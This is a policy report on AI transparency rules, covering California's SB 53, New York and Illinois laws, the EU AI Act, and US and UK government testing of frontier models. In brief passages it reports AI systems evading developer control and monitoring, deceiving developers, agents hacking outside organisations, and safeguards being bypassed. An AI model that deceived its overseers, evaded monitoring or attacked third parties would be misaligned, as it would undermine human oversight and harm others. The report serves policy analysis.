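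The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required far more public disclosure. Large developers would have had to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They could choose how often to do so, but had to state the interval in days in their published safety protocol, the forerunner of the framework. In a 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, promised that companies would publish their risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property.

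Wiener then agreed to amendments to the bill. According to the committee's July analysis, they would also have required companies to publish assessments of "dangerous capabilities" from internal use, such as a model's ability to assist in a cyberattack or evade its developer's control, and the thresholds used to identify these capabilities. If any model reached a threshold for the first time, the developer would have had to report it to the Attorney General within 15 days, whether or not it had released the model.

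The July text didn't require companies to disclose training compute, standard benchmark scores or coding uplift, which forecasters wanted, and companies could have redacted a good deal. But companies would regularly have published documents about their internal models, which could have given Epoch AI the documentation it needs before adding a model to its database. Assessments of dangerous capabilities would probably have included at least some test results.

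By 5 September, amendments had replaced publication with confidential summaries. The final bill also dropped the separate category of dangerous capabilities and the duty to report a model that crossed a threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's September analysis lists the move to confidential summaries among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

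In July, the committee argued for publishing the assessments because the most serious risks may appear well before deployment, when no transparency report exists. It cited the governor's working group, which had warned that capable systems might learn to deceive their developers and get around oversight, and had noted that rules on internal deployment are common for other risky technologies. The committee said publication would help officials, experts and the public prepare. In September, it used the same passage from the working group to justify sending confidential summaries to the state, but omitted the sentence about helping experts and the public.

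In their July letter, the trade groups mainly warned against publishing too much detail. They compared describing a company's cybersecurity measures to posting a plan of a bank's security cameras online, along with the guards' routines and the times when staff empty the vault. They also quoted the working group's advice to be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities. Chamber of Progress added that detailed transparency reports would weaken companies' competitive edge. Neither letter singled out the assessments of internal use. In September the trade groups objected even to the confidential version, arguing that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that the state would struggle to protect them from criminals and foreign adversaries.

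California's constitution requires lawmakers to give a reason when a law limits public access to government records. To justify keeping assessments of internal use secret, they found that the assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold an account of how a model evaded monitoring, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model exists or the month staff began using it. The July bill already allowed companies to redact information for public safety and cybersecurity, so keeping the whole document secret goes further than the stated reason requires.

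A better argument for confidentiality is that it may make companies more candid. A developer that has to publish its assessment may ask lawyers to remove anything embarrassing, and the state would then receive the same bland text as everyone else. If so, the September change gave the state better information but left the public with less. Only the Office of Emergency Services could judge whether companies are more candid in confidence.

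Anthropic supported the final bill. In a letter to the committee, it argued that without legal requirements, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Preventing cutbacks in disclosure is probably SB 53's main benefit to outside forecasters. Companies were already publishing system cards, and the law now requires large developers to keep the risk summaries, but not the benchmark results. The committee listed the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts rely on such information, as a supporter in July and again in September, although it warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the final amendments.

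### What New York and Illinois add

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments then made it much more similar to SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences minor but meaningful, and consider the convergence more important.

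Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely mirrors the other two laws and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but doesn't require large developers to publish frameworks until 2028. It also requires independent audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. New York's original bill had a similar requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry.

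The two later laws add very little to public knowledge of internal models. All three laws use the 10²⁶ threshold, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out, so they apply to much the same models. The law firm also describes a voluntary framework that one company designed to meet all three states' requirements. Someone who had read that company's framework for California would learn little by looking for New York and Illinois versions.

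Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. Other states may follow, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. But the consensus is about policies, so more states could adopt it without giving trackers any new measurements.

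Rules on sharing reports between agencies could matter more. SB 53 allows California officials to pass critical safety incident reports and certain whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't list internal-use summaries among the documents they can share. The law doesn't expressly ban officials from sharing these summaries, but its requirement to limit access probably prevents them from doing so routinely. A federal team about to test a model, or a regulator in New York or Illinois, has no clear way to find out what the developer told California about it. Arnold and Llerena criticise limits of this kind, which also make it harder for any one agency to compare companies' reports across states and publish a combined figure.

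### Federal attempts to override the state laws

As of the start of December 2026, no federal statute overrides any of these laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws by other means. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

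The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. No court has settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, which might have provided a test, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states had kept legislating.

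Congress can override SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day, with no later action. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

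The bill's wording would determine which disclosures useful to forecasters states could still require. A ban on new transparency obligations could stop California from amending SB 53 to require, say, the publication of training compute. The effect on existing state obligations is less clear. Trahan's more recent outline, from 19 November, calls for "floor preemption", which would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. That could leave room for stronger state disclosure rules, though someone would have to decide whether a requirement to publish a number makes a law more protective. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then control the House.

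A federal law would not necessarily give the public more information. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations, which might produce better evidence than the state laws do. But PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that the bill would exempt assessment reports given to the government from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal counterpart of California's Public Records Act.

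### The five questions for each document

New York's and Illinois's published frameworks get broadly the same answers as California's, except that the duty in Illinois begins in 2028. For the three California documents, the answers are:

| Question | Frontier AI framework | Transparency report | Internal-use risk summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Being a large frontier developer | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
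| What must the developer report? | Its approach to catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | A summary of the assessment, with no set contents |
| Who receives it? | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| How soon? | Material changes within 30 days; a review every year | By the day of deployment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
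| Does it contain a comparable number? | No | Only the release date | None required |

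## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers to record several numbers that SB 53 leaves out, including training compute, but almost all of these numbers go to regulators. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

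The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU rules can cover smaller models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold shouldn't be classified that way.

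In July 2025, the AI Office published a voluntary code of practice that describes in detail how to comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign the code must find another way to show the AI Office that it complies, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025).

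### Who receives what

The Act and the code divide information among the AI Office, the national authorities of EU member states, companies that build products on a model, and the public. Four documents matter most to forecasters:

| Document | When the company must have it ready | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of systemic risk | Within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of the company learning that it will | The AI Office | Possibly the model's name, on an official list |
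| Model Documentation Form | When it places the model on the EU market | The AI Office and national authorities, on request; companies building on the model get their part without asking | Nothing, unless the company chooses to publish |
| Model Report | Before it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market | The AI Office | Sometimes a summary |
| Training-data summary | When it places the model on the EU market | Everyone | The whole summary |

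Companies must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Regulators don't automatically receive the Model Documentation Form. The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) says that the AI Office must give a legal basis and purpose for each request, and ask only for the items it strictly needs for its work at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The AI Office might therefore struggle to justify asking every company for its training compute just to chart the industry's progress.

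### The Model Documentation Form

The form gives each group of readers a different level of detail. For the fields most useful to forecasters, it works like this:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Number of parameters, to at least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Training compute | Number of operations, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
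| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | The same figure | Nothing |
| Release date | Date of first release anywhere, and date in the EU | The same dates | The same dates |

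The AI Office could use its version of the form to check a company's reported training compute in much the same way as Epoch AI estimates it from outside. The form's sample entries include 73 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training that model would take about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If its developer had reported 2 × 10²⁴, the AI Office would have reason to ask why. This method can overstate the total for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, since the form records all of them. The chip-days would provide a second check.

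National authorities receive much less information. The computing figures they get are too imprecise to distinguish a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations from one trained with 2.9 × 10²⁵. They might be able to tell the two apart by energy use, which the form gives more precisely, but a company can enter "N/A" for energy if its computing supplier hasn't provided the information needed for an estimate.

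The size ranges reveal little about the size of frontier models. The top range is "more than 1 trillion parameters", so a model with 1.1 trillion falls in the same range as one with 10 trillion. Companies that build on the model see only that range, and they too must treat the information they receive as confidential.

The form records when the public could first use a model, but not when the developer's own staff could first use it. It also has no field for benchmark scores or coding uplift. Of the five disclosures that would help forecasters most, it contains only half of the fourth. It includes training compute but not how a company divides its computing between research and serving customers.

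An unreleased model could still appear on the form indirectly. Suppose a company keeps its strongest model internal and sells a cheaper one trained on that model's output. The company should describe the internal model in the field on how it obtained its training data, which includes any models that generated artificial data. The AI Office and national authorities could see it there. The field for models that a new model modifies would not apply, because it covers only models already on the market. SB 53's transparency report has no field for training data sources, so California might never learn of the connection.

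### The Model Report

A company must create a Model Report before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market. According to Latham & Watkins, the report's main contents are the model's design, the company's risk assessments, and any available reports from outside evaluators or security auditors. The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because people have started using the model very differently.

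Two other parts of the report are closer to what forecasters want. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a requirement to describe how the model "has been used", including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The company must also describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A forecaster could learn a great deal from that plan about whether recent progress is likely to continue.

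The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has nothing equivalent, so a company might have to discuss with the AI Office a subject that it could leave out of its disclosures in California. It would not have to give a figure for coding uplift, though. It could report that its engineers use the model to write most of their training code without saying how much faster the work goes.

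The public can see a summary of the Model Report only under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the commitment as publishing summaries "as necessary". According to Latham & Watkins, this means companies must publish a summary if it is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They don't have to publish one to help outsiders follow AI progress.

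Independent researchers who read a public summary might notice a badly designed test that both the company and the AI Office had missed. This is the best reply to a company that could argue a summary is unnecessary because the AI Office can assess the risks from the full report. SB 53 avoids this argument by requiring large developers to publish summaries.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the Act requires recipients of information from the Model Documentation Form to keep it confidential. Oliver and Bommasani say that the article protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets in particular, and that recipients must have adequate cybersecurity. A company could well call its exact training compute a trade secret, since the figure would help rivals work out how it achieved its results.

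Companies also submit notifications and Model Reports to the AI Office privately. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they do so through EU SEND, a platform designed to keep documents confidential.

These rules restrict only the recipients, so a company can still publish its own figures. The code encourages signatories to consider releasing all or part of the form, but doesn't require it. Each company therefore decides whether to publish its training compute, as it did before the Act.

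### When the duties begin

Most of the duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, meaning it first makes the model available there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this can happen through downloads, cloud services, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. A launch limited to the United States would not normally count, so the form has separate fields for the first release anywhere and the first release in the EU.

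A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated. The Commission's guidelines describe two methods, much like Epoch AI's. This gives the AI Office figures it can compare across companies, possibly before a model has finished training.

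The AI Office could learn about a model months before the public does. In a hypothetical case, on 1 March a company starts training a model that it expects to take 3 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to sell in the EU from 1 November. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it has signed the code and doesn't yet have a safety framework, it must write one within four weeks of the notification. Its staff start using the model in July. The company must complete the Model Report and the form by 1 November.

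The AI Office would have known about the model for seven and a half months by the time it went on sale. But it wouldn't learn from the notification that the developer's staff had been using the model since July, though it might learn this from the Model Report shortly before the launch.

Suppose the company decides in October not to sell the model and keeps it for its own research. If internal use doesn't count as placing it on the market, the company never has to submit the Model Report or the form, and the AI Office has only the notification. If the company had planned this from the start, it might not have had to send the notification either.

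The official texts are inconsistent about whether companies must report models they don't plan to release. The Commission's FAQ says in one place that companies must notify it when *developing* a model with systemic risk, and in another that they must notify the AI Office of such models "to be placed on the EU market". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion can't cover every model still in development, because early notification would then make no sense. The most likely reading is that a company has to report a model it intends to sell in the EU but may not have to report one it intends to keep in-house.

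The Commission sometimes makes the Act sound broader. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that companies must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This statement could blur two questions that Pistillo separates, which are when the duties start and whether the Act covers a model at all. The duties may start early for a model that the Act covers, but that doesn't establish whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

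Unlike most of California's rules, the EU rules don't depend on a company's revenue. But they too might not cover a start-up that uses a powerful model only for its own research, because it hasn't placed the model on the market.

### Can internal use count?

The Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market. According to its FAQ, this covers models used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

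Anthropic's use of Claude might meet the first condition. If a model writes most of the code for a product Anthropic sells in Europe, a regulator could reasonably call the model's work essential to providing that product. Anthropic could reply that its engineers could write the code themselves, though more slowly, or that the model is helping to build next year's product rather than provide this year's. It could also argue that a model used only in San Francisco has never been available on the EU market.

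Pistillo argues more broadly that a company could place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff, if "commercial activity" means the same in the AI Act as in two other EU documents. Under the Act, a company makes AI available on the market by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. An EU regulation on products linked to deforestation defines the same phrase to include use in a trader's own business. But the Commission's FAQ on the AI Act counts only some internal processes, and that limit would have little purpose if all business use counted.

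A company can also come under the Act by "putting into service" an AI system, which is a product built around a model. The Act (European Union, 2024) counts supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU as putting it into service. Pistillo gives the example of a developer that opens an internal system to staff in its European offices. The phrase applies to systems, while the form and the Model Report are about models, but Pistillo argues that using a model inside such a system could bring the model under the Act too.

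The Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that also used its model for legal or personnel work would struggle to claim this exemption. One that used the model only for AI research would have a better case, though a court might not accept commercial research as "scientific". The Act could therefore fail to cover models used only for AI research, which are the internal models forecasters most want to know about.

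Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, described the Act as product legislation and said that using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this power might not extend to models that will never be sold. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

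Companies must publish a training-data summary for each general-purpose model they place on the EU market. A ruling that internal use counts as placing a model on the market would extend this requirement to internal models, giving the public at least that document. The summary wouldn't show how capable a model was, but it would give trackers proof that the model existed.

### What the public can see now

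The training-data summary is the main document about a model that the Act requires every provider to publish, including those that release their models openly. Companies use a template from the AI Office to describe the content they trained on, with categories that include web pages, private datasets, user data and synthetic data. The summary is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a company trained on its articles, but much less useful to a forecaster, who would need the amount of data and the size of the model to estimate training compute. Some companies haven't published a summary, and Soares reports that the Commission has asked them for more transparency.

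Article 52 of the Act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the list as of early December 2026.

The list could be valuable even if it contained only model names. Companies may have to notify the Commission while a model is still in training, so prompt publication could reveal an internal model months before its release. A company would probably object that the existence of an unannounced product is confidential business information. The Commission could avoid this objection by listing models only after release, but then the list would mostly repeat what trackers already know. It would still confirm that each listed model is in the systemic-risk category, usually because it passed 10²⁵ operations. Trackers often have to guess whether a model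 has passed that threshold.

The Commission has been reluctant to discuss even models that may already be on sale. In September it declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the Commission's threat to recall models.

The code is voluntary, and Latham & Watkins note that companies can sign some chapters without the others. Soares names OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories and describes their commitments under the safety and security chapter, which contains the Model Report. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the Act's own requirements, including notification and the training-data summary, but it hasn't promised to write a Model Report in the code's format. Latham & Watkins expect the AI Office to look for comparable standards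 from companies that don't sign.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office has few people for technical work on this scale; its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

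On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. The subjects included protection against security threats, access for outside testers and monitoring of models after release. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

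The Commission didn't name the companies that had to answer its requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The answers could include training compute for many of the world's leading models, but the public doesn't know exactly what the AI Office asked.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These cases may force the Commission to clarify how far the Act applies to models still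 in testing.

The Commission is also preparing rules for its investigations. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* says that the draft would require companies to give the Commission timely access to their models on request, and would let it order urgent temporary measures. Independent experts could take part but would have to protect sensitive information.

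The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three official ways to report problems that are now available: a tool for whistleblowers, a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and a complaint tool for the public. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to tell the AI Office about a model that their company should have reported. The AI Office treats all such reports as confidential, so this too would inform the regulator without directly informing the public.

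A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reports that the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on schedule. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, so the public may have to wait until then for many of these models' training-data summaries.

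## Government testing before release

California and the EU rely mainly on companies to describe their own models. A government laboratory can instead run the same tests on every company's model, which could produce the comparable scores that the disclosure laws don't provide. In the United States, however, this testing began as a voluntary arrangement with a few companies, and most of the results have stayed private.

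Under a testing agreement, a company gives government evaluators access to its models, often before release, and the evaluators tell the company what they find. Signing an agreement is voluntary, whereas companies that violate SB 53 or the EU AI Act can be fined.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, describes memoranda giving its new AI Safety Institute access to "major new models" before and after public release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to test models and reduce their risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

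The announcement ties the government's access to a model's release. A company that planned to keep a model for its own research could reasonably have concluded that its agreement didn't cover that model, though it could still have offered the government access.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported that Lutnick wanted more emphasis on innovation but did not intend to abandon safety concerns. CAISI stayed within the Commerce Department's NIST and became the industry's main federal contact for testing.

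On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties to the earlier agreements had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't describe the changes. Neither it nor the 2024 announcement mentions Meta. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new agreements.

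CAISI has since changed its name again and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins when a company gives CAISI access to a model. The May 2026 announcement mentions testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research, but sets no minimum period for any of them. Evaluators might have a model for months before its launch or for a few days.

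Companies often reduce or remove a model's safeguards for the test. A released model may refuse to write a program for attacking a computer network, so testing that version would partly measure how well the company had trained it to refuse. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. But the score may be higher than any Epoch AI or METR could get from the released version, so plotting both scores on one chart could be misleading.

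Staff from across government can take part in testing, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators could ask about weapons in detail that would be dangerous to publish. Such detailed questions probably make the test better, but they make the result harder to share. Even if officials released only a percentage score, outsiders would struggle to interpret it without knowing how hard the questions were.

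A company may improve its product in response to CAISI's findings, but it does so voluntarily. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that CAISI has no authority to restrict a model.

Any publication of results comes last, and neither announcement promises it. The American institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before release on cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. In their joint report of December 2024, o1 solved 45% of a set of public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. A forecaster could use this result because the report names the model and the test, and includes scores for a rival company's models. But the report came out about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, so it gave no advance notice of the model's abilities.

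The o1 evaluation also covered AI development, which matters directly to forecasts of automated AI research. The May 2026 announcement focuses on abilities and risks related to national security. CAISI may still test models on AI development, but its stated purpose gives it less reason to do so than to test them on hacking.

### What CAISI has published

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models that no public tracker could test. The number of unreleased models it tested is unclear, because the total appears to include evaluations made after release and CAISI may have evaluated the same model more than once.

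At least five assessments of named models are public, including the two from before CAISI got its name:

| Published | Models | Developer | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic | US and UK institutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | US and UK institutes |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | CAISI |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | CAISI |
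| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | CAISI and UK institute |

Two of the five concern American developers. If those two are the only published results on American models, the public has seen results from fewer than one in 20 of the evaluations CAISI had completed by May. The other three concern Chinese developers. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI didn't need a testing agreement to study them.

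Reports on Chinese models can still contain useful figures about American ones. The September 2025 report compared DeepSeek's models with several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The comparison helped forecasters judge how far China was from the frontier, but it gave them no information about American companies' unreleased models, because all the models tested were already public.

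Government policy partly explains why Chinese models dominate the list. The AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quotes this instruction in a letter to Lutnick and complains that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing those findings. There are also commercial reasons to treat the two countries' models differently. An American company that shares a model in confidence might stop cooperating if CAISI published an embarrassing result, while DeepSeek has no such arrangement with CAISI.

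CAISI's public reporting slowed further in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies themselves, and cited both DeepSeek evaluations as examples of CAISI's public work.

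The pause was only partial, because the assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But in August, Khanna was still asking why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports. CAISI had also lost two leaders by then. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months.

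In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the center. The questions have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, while the best models reached about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which should keep the benchmark useful for longer.

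DualChem could become a good public series on chemistry risks if Scale repeats the test as new models come out. It wouldn't help much in estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, since a model could improve greatly at writing software without improving at chemistry. Scale ran these tests itself, so they don't make CAISI's own results under the testing agreements any more public.

### The UK's anonymous trends

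The UK AI Security Institute publishes more from its confidential testing by not naming the systems or linking results to particular companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 leading AI systems in this way.

The institute's figures include:

| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Result in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
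| Success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a human expert an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Time for experts to get around safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes for one model | More than 7 hours for a model released six months later |

The institute also estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles about every eight months. At that rate, it multiplies by about 2.8 each year. Forecasters can use this estimate as a growth rate from a body with better access to the companies than most outsiders have. They can also compare it with METR's time horizons, though METR mixes cybersecurity with software and machine learning tasks.

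The software result is probably more relevant to automated AI research, but like other test scores, it can't replace measuring how much a model helps with coding inside a company.

Because the results are also anonymous, forecasters can't tell from the averages which company is ahead, or separate out the released models to see how much better the unreleased ones are. One company's exceptional internal model might barely move an average that covers several companies. Readers also can't match a result to an entry in Epoch AI's database to fill in a missing score.

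Publishing trends without naming models still discloses something, and companies may accept it more readily than reports on individual models. The institute names models in some separate assessments, such as those it produced with the US on o1 and Kimi K3. It can therefore use either form, depending on the security risks and what the developer allows.

### Did testing become compulsory in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. The White House then considered a mandatory review of powerful models. The Next Web reported that a draft executive order would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump rejected the order on 21 May because he was concerned it could weaken America's lead in AI.

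Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for companies to share models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Companies can ask whether a model they are developing qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they offer the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

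The order states that it does not create any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created one without a basis in an existing law or a new act of Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used existing law to apply export controls to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things.

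Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed promises Anthropic had made, including to detect security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council notes that the two sides negotiated privately, so other companies have no clear guidance on what the government expects.

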